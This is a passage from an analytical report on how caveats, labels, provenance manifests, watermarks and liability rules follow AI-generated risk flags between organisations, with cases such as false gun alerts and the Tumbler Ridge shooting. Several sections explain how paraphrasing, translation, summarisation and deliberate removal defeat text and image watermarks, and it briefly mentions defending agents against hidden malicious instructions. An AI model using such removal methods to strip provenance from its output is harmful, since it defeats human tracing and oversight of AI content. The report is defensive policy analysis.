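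An officer could learn little from the 90 per cent figure even if he had seen it. Guns appear so rarely on school cameras that a system can make very few mistakes per image and still produce mostly false alerts, as in the smuggling example. The outcome then depends on the people who review the alerts and on whether anyone learns what they decided.

### Tips about child abuse

Platforms send police far more AI-assisted reports than any school does. American law requires a company that finds apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to police around the world. Companies find much of this material with software that recognises copies of known images or classifies new ones.

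Police forces reject a large share of these reports. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 from NCMEC in 2024 and found that 99,375 (48 per cent) did not concern a crime under German law. In Ireland, police confirmed abuse material in 852 of 4,192 referrals in 2020 and classed 471 as false positives, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. These numbers do not measure how often the software is wrong, because an accurate report can describe something that is legal in Germany or contain too little for the police to act on. The totals also include reports that began with a person rather than software.

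*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University, looks at the reasons through interviews with 66 people in companies, government and charities. Officers told the researchers they could not easily pick out the reports that might lead to a child in danger. Two reports could look the same on arrival even though one led to an abuser and the other to someone who had shared a tasteless meme. Companies often left out details that would have helped, sometimes because their engineers had not set up the reporting form well.

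Whether a company's employees viewed a file before reporting it has legal consequences. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California held that an investigator had acted unconstitutionally by opening four email attachments without a warrant. Google's software had matched the attachments to known abuse images, and the company had reported them without any employee looking at them. Other American appeals courts have allowed similar searches. If a company doesn't record whether a person has viewed a file, investigators may have to get a warrant to find out what it contains.

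Meta told the US senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that the quality and usefulness of its reports were "of utmost importance", that it had built tools to maintain them, and that it reported more to NCMEC than any of its peers because it invested more in detection. The last point is a reply to the accusation that Meta's apps are unusually dangerous, but a high volume of reports doesn't show that they are useful. A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report abuse, while reporting a harmless picture has almost no consequences for it, so it has good reason to send doubtful cases and leave the police to check them.

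### Experiments on over-reliance

These are all known failures, so they can't show how recipients usually behave. Experiments can, because researchers decide in advance when the AI will be wrong and count how often people follow it anyway, a behavior they call *over-reliance*.

Confidence figures have helped less than one might expect. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the model's confidence trusted it more when that confidence was high and less when it was low. But their decisions did not become more accurate, partly because they had little information that the model lacked. A Service C officer who sees a low score and has no other information about the traveller is in much the same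 position.

Explanations can make people rely too much on an AI's output. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found a more hopeful result in five studies with 731 people, who used a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze alone. The two results are compatible because some explanations are easier to check than others. An officer can check "high risk because container 4471 was declared empty" with one telephone call, but has nothing to check in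 "high risk because of unusual travel patterns".

The wording of a warning matters too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

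Changing how people receive AI advice may work better than changing the words that come with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people a nutrition task with AI advice. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. A police department that adopted one could expect its officers to complain and perhaps try to get round it.

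All five studies used simple tasks with low stakes, and none tested police. But a computer's output can also sway trained professionals. In a 2012 study that the Washington Post describes, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when a computer had put the print near the top of its list. The senior British officials in the election-security exercise were much more sceptical of AI, but they had time to discuss it.

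### Lost, ignored and misunderstood warnings

When a provider lengthens its caveat after learning of a wrongful arrest, the change helps only if the recipient received the original caveat and did not understand it.

The cancellation at Kenwood was *lost*, meaning that it existed but the people who needed it did not have it when they acted. Caveats are lost in the same way when a recipient drops them before forwarding a flag, and the Canadian police sent most of their documents about Maher Arar without any written caveats. Clearer wording does not help in these cases. The remedy is to send every correction to everyone who received the original and to make people check an alert's current status before they act on it. Baltimore County's new instruction that principals should call the safety director is a simple form of that check. Its annual reminders are less certain to help, since a principal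 can know the rule and still not know that an alert is false.

The St Louis detectives ignored their warning. Their department had a policy, and the lead detective admitted in court that his method was unreliable. More training might have made some difference, but he had an unsolved assault and a suspect's name, and nobody stopped him. This calls for someone with the power to refuse, such as the two commanders in Detroit or a judge who sees the match report. It also calls for consequences for going ahead anyway, such as suspending a police force's access or the prospect of a lawsuit like Osorio's.

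A warning is *misunderstood* when the recipient means to follow it but draws the wrong conclusion. An officer who reads "93% match" as near-certainty may think a line-up is all the further investigation he needs. The provider should instead give him a figure that shows how likely the match is to be correct, such as how often matches from images of this quality have proved correct. If nobody has measured that, it would be better to send no percentage. The provider should also list the other candidates and say which evidence would count as independent.

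These failures can occur together. If the ACLU's account is right, Dillon's match arrived without a caveat, the investigating officer disregarded his own department's order, and the judge saw a percentage that was easy to misread. Fixing only one of these failures might not have protected him. Even a perfect caveat in the email would have gone to an officer who already had that instruction in writing, although a judge who read the caveat might have refused the warrant.

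The provider usually can't tell from outside which failure occurred. The sheriff's sergeant sent an email, and eight months later deputies in another county arrested a man. Unless the recipient has to report what it did with a match and how the case ended, the provider will learn only of the few mistakes that reach a court or a newspaper.

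## Can technical labels make the conditions travel with an output?

Caveats and corrections can get lost before they reach the people who need them, as the cancellation at Kenwood High School did. Software could prevent some of these losses by attaching the conditions to the assessment. It might show the recipient the conditions, prove later where the assessment came from, or prevent a forbidden use, though a tool that does one of these well may be useless for another.

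Suppose Company A sends the flag on the traveller as a one-page PDF. The page shows the score of 82, two paragraphs of explanation that a language model wrote, and this label:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2, run on 1 September 2026 |
| Validated population | People in one country's port records; untested elsewhere |
| Threshold | Flags at 80 or above; in general screening, about 8 in 100 flagged travellers were smugglers |
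| Permitted use | A lead for further inquiry, not grounds for detention |
| Expiry | 1 October 2026 |
| Corrections | Company A's corrections desk, quoting flag 20417 |

Company A could fill in the 8-in-100 figure only if Agency B reported how earlier flags had turned out. An officer has to read and understand most of these fields, but software can act on the expiry date automatically.

### Telling the recipient

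Cyber-security teams exchange reports about attacks that could embarrass a victim or alert the attacker. Many of them use a very simple label, set out in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to such attacks. Its protocol has four labels:

- RED: only the individual recipients may have the information.
- AMBER: recipients may share it with people who need to know in their own organisation and among its clients. A stricter version, AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
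- GREEN: recipients may share it within their community, but not publicly.
- CLEAR: recipients may share it with anyone.

Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get the source's explicit permission, so a coloured word at the top of a page works as originator control. People can follow it without special software. But APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018) points out that the protocol covers only who may receive the information. AMBER+STRICT would forbid Agency B to forward the flag, but if Company A allowed forwarding, no colour would forbid Service C's officers to detain someone because of it. FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (2017) fills this gap with a separate category for what a recipient may do with the information.

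Armed forces want software to read the label as well. NATO has a standard for confidentiality labels, STANAG 4774, and one for binding labels to data, STANAG 4778. Isode (2026), which sells software for this purpose, reports that NATO is moving to make STANAG 4774 mandatory. The software compares the label with the reader's clearance, as with the tags on allied images. It can also translate another country's labels into local ones.

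Some labels are bound to their files more strongly than others. In a strong binding, the software computes a *hash*, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash and the label together. Nobody can then move a less restrictive label onto a sensitive file without detection. In a product from the German company INFODAS, any change to a file invalidates its label and blocks the file's release from a classified network. This is safe but inconvenient, since a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake needs a new label.

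Translation between labels could be a bigger problem for the traveller. If Service C's system has only one category of flag, it has no equivalent for "a lead for further inquiry". Whoever sets up the translation will have to use that one category, which may allow detention.

### Proving where an assessment came from

Service C's officers might later insist that the flag they received had no label, or that the score was 98. A signed record of origin could settle the matter. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works like this:

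1. The software that makes a file writes a *manifest*, a set of statements about where the file came from, how anyone edited it, and whether AI was involved.
2. It computes a hash of the file and adds this to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the signer, here Company A.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature and computes the hash again. If anyone has changed the score or the manifest, the check fails.

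*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, emphasises that a successful check does not show that the content is true. A flag can have a valid signature and still be false. A missing manifest proves nothing either, because Company A may never have attached one or somebody may have removed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends using manifests alongside watermarks, logs and contracts.

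Most people use Content Credentials for photographs and video, though the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* (2025) recommends them for text too. Young and colleagues note that text can carry them only in formats with room for metadata, such as PDF and Office files. Company A could attach a manifest to its PDF, but not to a score that someone reads out over the telephone.

A *watermark* is a mark in the content itself. For an image, software changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a detector looks for the changes. The mark often contains little more than a reference number that leads to a fuller record.

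The software marks text through the choice of words. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) describes a widely studied method. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that can reproduce the lists later counts the green tokens.

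If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A detector that requires four standard deviations above the average, the threshold Tamim and Khan used, needs at least 129 green tokens in that text, and at least 19 in a text of only 20 tokens. Short texts are therefore hard to mark, and a name with a score beside it can't be marked this way at all, because the model has no choice of words.

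### Preventing a forbidden use

The *Trusted Data Format* (TDF) is an encrypted container with an access policy attached. The office that oversees the US intelligence agencies hosts its specification, according to Virtru's *OpenTDF*. If Company A put the flag in such a container, its software would encrypt the PDF and leave the key on a server. When an officer tried to open it, the server would check whether he met the policy, for example whether he worked for Agency B and whether the flag was still in date, and release the key only if he did. Kiteworks' *Trusted Data Format for Secure Data Sharing Compliance* adds that the server repeats this check at every attempt, that the owner can withdraw access without recalling copies, and that the system logs each decision. Virtru and Kiteworks both sell this technology.

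If Agency B forwarded the container, nobody at Service C could open it until Company A changed the policy, so someone would have to ask Company A first, as under originator control. However, someone at Agency B could open the container and send Service C a copy of the contents. The container is good at stopping careless forwarding, but a determined official can easily get round it.

It also can't enforce the condition that matters most to the traveller. A server can check who a reader is, but not whether he will detain someone afterwards. Company A could admit Service C's investigators and exclude its arrest teams. That would help a little, but an investigator could still phone the arrest team. The server also creates practical problems, because a border post that loses its connection can't open its flags, and a foreign service may not want a company's server to record whom it is investigating.

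*Sticky policies* are a related research idea. In a version that Marco Casassa Mont and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard proposed in 2003, the data travel encrypted with their conditions attached. A trusted third party releases the key only after the recipient accepts the conditions, and keeps a record of that promise. This would give Company A an assurance from Service C itself, which its contract with Agency B could not. Company A would still have to find out whether Service C kept its promise.

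An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email and databases, might combine the flag with other records at Agency B and send the result abroad before any person has read it. *Information-flow tracking* is a way to control this. Software labels every piece of data the agent uses, and anything the agent produces from that data inherits its restrictions. Before the agent sends an email, ordinary software, rather than the language model, checks whether the restrictions on the contents allow it, so a mistake by the model is not enough to release the data. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design of this kind intended mainly to protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

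Within a single system, tracking could fix the weakness in NATO's tags, because coordinates that software took from a "not for targeting" image would keep the restriction. But restrictions accumulate. A weekly report based on 500 flags would inherit the earliest expiry date and the narrowest circulation of any of them, and soon hardly anyone would be allowed to read it. Somebody would then have to judge which summaries were harmless, and officials would need a way to remove the restrictions from those.

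### What survives as the flag moves

Suppose Agency B forwards the PDF, and an officer at Service C takes a screenshot of it. A clerk then paraphrases the explanation, and Service C's AI system summarises the week's flags for the border posts. The table shows roughly what would be left after each step.

| | Label printed on the page | Signed manifest | Watermark in the explanation | Encrypted container |
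|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding | Survives | Survives if no system rebuilds the file | Survives | Survives, but Service C needs permission to open it |
| Screenshot | Survives if it is in the picture | Lost | Survives if someone copies the words exactly | Lost |
| Paraphrase | Survives if the clerk keeps it | Lost | Often lost | Lost |
| AI summary | Survives if the model keeps it | Lost unless software carries it over | Usually lost | Lost unless software tracks the data |

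#### Forwarding

A system that receives a forwarded file may rebuild it and drop the metadata. The best evidence comes from social media. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to see.

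*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger test, in which the researchers made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files had detectable provenance signals. The platforms added an AI label to 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent). When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. Google's tool checks for SynthID, an invisible watermark. The sample is narrow because all the files showed someone walking down a street, but both tests found that platforms usually discard metadata, even though some now use it to label posts.

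Systems can also fail to recognise a record that is intact. In March 2026 a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, explains some of the failures. Meta's tool recorded the use of AI in a standard field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read, and Pinterest recognised OpenAI's manifests but not Google's. Service C's database could similarly receive the expiry date and ignore it.

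Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms, from January 2027, to keep standard provenance data where technically feasible. That may improve results on social media, but it does not oblige a border agency to keep a caveat.

#### Screenshots and edited images

A screenshot is a new file, so it lacks the original's manifest and encryption, but it keeps whatever was visible. Company A should therefore print the permitted use and expiry date right beside the score, so that an officer would have to crop the image to remove them.

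If the flag included an AI-generated image, such as a reconstruction of a blurred face, a watermark might outlast the metadata. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, altered watermarked images with five AI editors, then tested them with detectors set to raise a false alarm on about 1 per cent of unmarked images. At the main settings, the detectors still found seven of the eight kinds of watermark in 98.6 to 100 per cent of edited images, but found the eighth, Tree-Ring, in only 63 to 80 per cent. Further damage such as blurring and compression reduced detection of Tree-Ring to between 36 and 47 per cent, and of three others to between 80 and 97 per cent. Detection of the remaining four stayed above 99 per cent.

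*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that even the most advanced watermarks fail to survive AI editing. The disagreement may come from the kinds of watermark involved. Lee and Cho's eight watermarks all work through the random starting pattern from which a model builds an image. Lee and Cho cite a proof that AI regeneration removes watermarks that change the pixels only within a small limit. Their edits also weren't intended to remove the watermarks. Young and colleagues cite deliberate removal methods that work almost perfectly and do little damage to the image.

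*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that attackers can also copy some watermarks onto other images. A watermark alone is therefore weaker proof of origin than a signature. Young and colleagues prefer to combine the two. The watermark holds a reference number, which a checker can use to find a stored copy of the signed manifest if someone strips it from the file.

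#### Paraphrases

Text watermarks are more fragile. In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten methods with detectors set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. In their main test, the detector for a version of SynthID recognised 99.8 per cent of watermarked texts when they were unaltered, 49.8 per cent after heavy paraphrasing by a machine, and 23.2 per cent after machine translation into French and back. Another method, Unigram, did much better, with 87.7 per cent recognised after the paraphrasing and 92.1 per cent after the translation.

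Other tests are less encouraging. Tamim and Khan found that paraphrasing removed every Unigram watermark their detector had found. But the detector had missed 83 per cent of the texts even before paraphrasing, so their setup was a poor test of the method. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026), detectors found between 2.2 and 8.5 per cent of texts after paraphrasing. That result concerns diffusion language models, a less common type that doesn't have to write from left to right.

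Company A shouldn't count on a watermark in a two-paragraph explanation, particularly since a foreign service may translate the text. Even if the watermark survived, it would show only that Company A's model had probably written the explanation. The clerk's new version could still leave out "not grounds for detention".

#### Summaries by another AI

A watermark is even harder to detect after the text has been summarised. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a test in which software summarised watermarked answers and then expanded them to their original length. The detector's AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, fell from above 0.99 to 0.887, 0.757 and 0.597 for three kinds of watermark, where 0.5 is chance. Service C would leave a detector less text than this test did, because it would not expand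 its summary and might reduce the whole page to "82, suspected smuggling link".

The European Union has begun to address this step for marks of origin. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026) says that, under the EU's voluntary code, companies whose AI systems transform somebody else's content should keep existing metadata marks as far as is feasible. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also accepts that no single technique is good enough and calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary. These marks record that AI made or altered the content, but not what anyone may do with it. Service C could handle caveats similarly, using ordinary software to copy the permitted use, expiry date and flag number from each label into the summary so that the language model can't omit them.

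### After someone has read the flag

None of these tools can control what an officer does after he reads the conclusion. He can write down the traveller's name and the word "smuggling", tell a colleague or stop the man at the gate. Encryption only keeps out people who should not read the file, and Company A wants this officer to know what it says. Police arrests based on face matches have shown that even a perfectly delivered caveat would not solve this. Whether he respects the permitted use depends on Service C's rules and on who enforces them.

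Technology can still help establish what happened. The container's server could record that an officer opened the flag at 9.02, that the label was on the page, and that he opened no other records. If he detained the traveller at 9.04, he would struggle to claim that he had made further inquiries. The log would not show whether he read the label, or who read a printed copy. Company A should also keep its own copy of every flag it sends. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU code treats this kind of logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, which identifies a file by comparing its hash with a database.

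Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can do harm. In cyber-security, databases already delete or ignore old warnings automatically. The software described in Elastic's *Custom Threat Intelligence* reads a "valid until" field in each warning and applies a default period if the sender gave no date. With a similar default, Service C's database would eventually drop the flag even if Agency B had lost the label. But the default would have to be short, so it would also delete some correct flags that officers still needed.

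Recalling a flag is harder, because the recipient has to cooperate. Cyber-security teams use STIX, a common format for threat reports, which the standards body OASIS set out in *STIX™ Version 2.0. Part 1* (2017). Under section *3.4 Versioning*, only the creator of a report can revoke it, and revocation is permanent. But the standard does not specify what a recipient must do with a revoked report. Elastic's software treats it as expired, but another program could keep displaying it.

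The notice also has to reach everyone who has the flag. Suppose Agency B sent it to three services, and one of them sent it to four more. Company A knows only about Agency B, so each organisation must record where it sent the flag and pass the correction on. If the service that forwarded the flag overlooks the notice, five of the eight recipients will keep the false version. Any rating that a recipient's own model calculated from the flag will also remain, unless the recipient recorded which inputs the model used. Information-flow tracking could supply that record.

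Company A could avoid much of this by asking officers to look up flag 20417 on its server before they act. They would then see the flag's current status, even if they had only a screenshot showing its number. But the check takes time, and officers need a rule for when the server is down, such as treating the flag as unconfirmed.

A correction can matter even if it arrives after the detention. Company A's system can request a delivery receipt from each recipient's software. If Service C's system confirms receipt of the correction on Tuesday and its officers are still holding the traveller on Friday, the service cannot claim that it was not notified.

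## How much should a provider answer for another's free choice?

Service C's officers choose to detain the traveller, and people disagree about how far Company A and Agency B should answer for that choice. On the *free-choice view*, only Service C is responsible for the detention. On the *shared-responsibility view*, each organisation's share of responsibility depends on what it contributed, what it knew and what it could have prevented. On the *enterprise view*, whoever earns money from the flag should pay for the harm, even if it did nothing wrong.

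Two versions of the traveller's case help compare these views. In the deceit version, Service C promises Agency B in writing that its officers will only check shipping records. Service C has always kept its word until now, but this time it intends to detain the traveller. In the open version, Service C has published a rule that its officers detain everyone who is flagged, and Agency B sends the flag anyway.

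### A free choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied how people trace a harm back to its cause. Judges and ordinary people alike usually stop when they reach a human act that was free, deliberate and informed. Suppose a man drops a cigarette in some bracken, a stranger pours petrol on the dying fire, and the whole forest burns. Most people would say the stranger burned it down. If a breeze had revived the fire instead, they would blame the man who dropped the cigarette.

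The House of Lords reasoned similarly in 2007 about a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for an acquaintance. The acquaintance injected himself and died. The judges quashed the man's manslaughter conviction because the acquaintance was an informed adult who had chosen to inject. Supplying the drug was still a crime.

On this view, Service C's officers are adults responsible for their own service, and they can't pass part of the blame to a software company. The view also lets people supply useful things without supervising everyone who receives them.

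Providers escape responsibility less often under this view than it first appears, because Hart and Honoré did not count every act as free and informed. A person who acts on a mistake has not made an informed choice. If an officer detains the traveller because he thinks 82 is a probability, and Company A let him think so when it was only a rank, the detention traces back to Company A. Some duties also exist to guard against what other people may freely do. In an English case from 1948, a decorator left a customer's front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The decorator had to pay, even though the thief had acted freely.

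Service C's choice is free and informed in both versions of the traveller's case, so under the free-choice view Service C alone is responsible for the detention in both. That seems right if Service C lied, but hard to accept if it had announced what it would do. A defender can reply that Agency B is still responsible for sending the flag. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that criminal law needs a separate doctrine of complicity to blame the helper, because the law does not treat one person's free act as caused by another. With that addition the view is plausible, but it leaves open how much blame the helper deserves.

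### A share for each

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political theorist Robert Goodin tried to answer that question in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They grade a helper's blame by four things:

- how bad the main wrong was;
- how responsible the helper was for helping, which depends on whether they acted freely and whether they knew, or should have known, what their help would do;
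- how much the help contributed;
- how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

They roughly multiply the first three factors and then add something for a shared purpose. Nobody can measure these factors precisely, but multiplying them means that a helper who scores close to zero on any of the three deserves almost no blame unless they shared the purpose. In the deceit version, Agency B contributed a great deal, since the officers had no other reason to hold the traveller. But it had no reason to expect the detention, so it deserves almost no blame. In the open version, it contributed just as much and knew nearly everything, so it deserves a good deal of blame, even if it regrets what Service C does.

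A helper can bear this kind of blame and still have been right to help. Lepora and Goodin discuss the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in Zaire in 1994, in camps controlled by men who had just carried out a genocide and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other agencies stayed. On Lepora and Goodin's account, an agency that stayed could be complicit and still be right to stay, because the refugees needed food.

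The usual worry about this view is the problem of many hands, which Helen Nissenbaum described for computing. If one engineer at Company A chose the training data, another set the threshold, a clerk at Agency B approved the flag and an officer at Service C made the arrest, each can claim a share of the blame too small to matter. But blame doesn't have to add up to 100 per cent, and two people who rob a bank together are each fully to blame for the robbery. A harder objection is that the provider's share depends on what it knew, which gives it a reason to know little. Holding the provider responsible for what it should have known helps, but someone then has to decide how many questions a careful provider would have asked.

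### Whoever profits pays

The enterprise view begins with compensation. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a Californian waitress, Justice Roger Traynor argued that the bottler should pay whether or not anyone had been careless. A company can anticipate some dangers that its customers cannot. It can insure against the rest and spread the cost over the price of every bottle, whereas an injury may ruin the person who suffers it. European law now applies strict liability to defective software that injures people, but the enterprise view would also cover an assessment that was not defective.

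It can also cover harm that somebody chose to do. In 1968 a federal appeals court in New York heard a case about a drunken coastguardsman who turned wheels on the wall of a dry dock while returning to his ship, partly sinking the dock. The court held the government liable because damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. By that reasoning, wrongful detention is a characteristic risk of selling flags to border services. The parallel is imperfect because the sailor worked for the government, while Service C's officers do not work for Company A.

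Company A would pay the same amount in both versions. Paying does not imply fault, and the company can bear the loss more easily than the traveller, though the payment may seem unfair in the deceit version. The company would also have a reason to find out where its flags go, because its insurer would ask. In 1996, Nissenbaum similarly recommended strict liability for defective software sold to consumers, and she wanted to keep it separate from the question of who is accountable.

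The view cannot capture how much worse Agency B acted in the open version than when it was deceived. Agency B also makes no profit, so a defender would have to say that taxpayers should compensate the traveller because they benefit from the flags. Company A would bear the cost of every wrongful detention, including those by Service C, but it would receive only the price of a flag, not the value to the public of each smuggler caught. It might then withhold flags that do more good than harm.

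### The argument that someone else would supply it

Providers often answer all three views by saying that the recipient would get the assessment elsewhere. If true, this matters a good deal to the consequences of refusing. Suppose Agency B's flags lead to 200 unlawful detentions a year, and Service C could get nine in ten of those flags from another supplier. Refusing to send the flags would prevent only about 20 of the 200 detentions. If the other supplier attached no caveats and flagged more innocent people, refusing could even make things worse.

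The claim that another supplier would step in is often false or not quite true. The substitute may cost more, arrive later or rest on poorer records, and the person making the argument usually wants to keep the customer. Every supplier can also make the same argument. If three companies each reason that their own refusal would change nothing, Service C can buy from all of them. Derek Parfit answered in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes no difference.

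Even so, the provider may be complicit. A getaway driver is still an accomplice if the gang had a second driver waiting. Lepora and Goodin require only that the help could have been essential to one way the wrong might have happened, even if the wrong would have happened without it. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons. Someone offers him a job developing them, and if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. If only results count, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this ignores George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Likewise, when Britain suspended some intelligence sharing over the US boat strikes, the strikes continued, but Britain had reduced its own part in them.

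OpenAI has recently set the argument aside for one kind of output. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when they can find it elsewhere online. A determined person can still search for it, but searching is not a perfect substitute for a chatbot that reconstructs an attack, including the weapons and how the attacker got them, because the chatbot saves that person work.

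### Tumbler Ridge

Withholding an assessment can also lead to deaths. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

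The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the suspect had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

The reasons for that decision are in dispute. Thirty new lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and that the department responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim that the department's head was involved "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. The chats might show how alarming they were, but British Columbia's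 attorney general told reporters that OpenAI has refused to give them to the province (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Under the looser threshold that O'Leary's letter describes, reviewers can now refer a user who seems likely to be violent soon, even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI began changing its criteria several months before the letter, and so before the attack, but O'Leary did not mention whether anyone had reviewed accounts it had already banned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.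 The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

British Columbia is now suing too, and asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It could have, but that will be difficult to prove. The police had already been to her home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns from it. A referral might have given them a reason to keep guns away from her, or it might have led only to another visit.

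In 1969 a student in California told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, but nobody warned the woman. Two months later the student killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. An OpenAI reviewer is not a user's therapist, and it isn't publicly known whether the Tumbler Ridge attacker had named anyone.

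In this case the attacker made the dangerous free choice, not a recipient. On the free-choice view, she alone is responsible for the murders, unless OpenAI had a duty like the decorator's to guard against them. On the shared-responsibility view, OpenAI is more responsible, because it had a warning that the police lacked and could have passed it on with almost no sacrifice. Keeping quiet is not complicity in Lepora and Goodin's sense, which requires a contribution, though the families also allege that ChatGPT aided the attack. A telephone company does not pay for every crime that people plan by phone, and the enterprise view would likewise make OpenAI pay only if chatbots add to the risk of such attacks.

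### When the warning is wrong

OpenAI's critics know how this story ended, but its reviewers did not at the time. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement causes individuals and families. That statement is self-interested, but needless police involvement does cause harm. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures. The police cleared him after searching his emails, photographs and location history, but Google did not restore his account.

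Fear of being reported may also stop people from talking. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that its reviewers might pass threatening chats to the police. Someone who has violent thoughts but no wish to act on them may be better off telling a chatbot than telling nobody, particularly if the chatbot persuades them to seek help.

To take invented numbers, suppose reviewers see 10,000 alarming accounts a year, and five belong to people who will carry out an attack. Under a strict threshold, they refer 200 accounts to the police, including two of the five. Under a looser one, they refer 2,000, including four. The police then visit 1,800 more people to reach two more attackers, and they won't stop every attacker they reach. If a visit means a calm conversation with an officer and a nurse, most people would probably accept that for the chance of saving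 eight lives, and some of those visited would be glad of the help. The extra visits are much harder to accept if the police arrive as they did at Kenwood High School, where they pointed guns at a boy who had been eating crisps.

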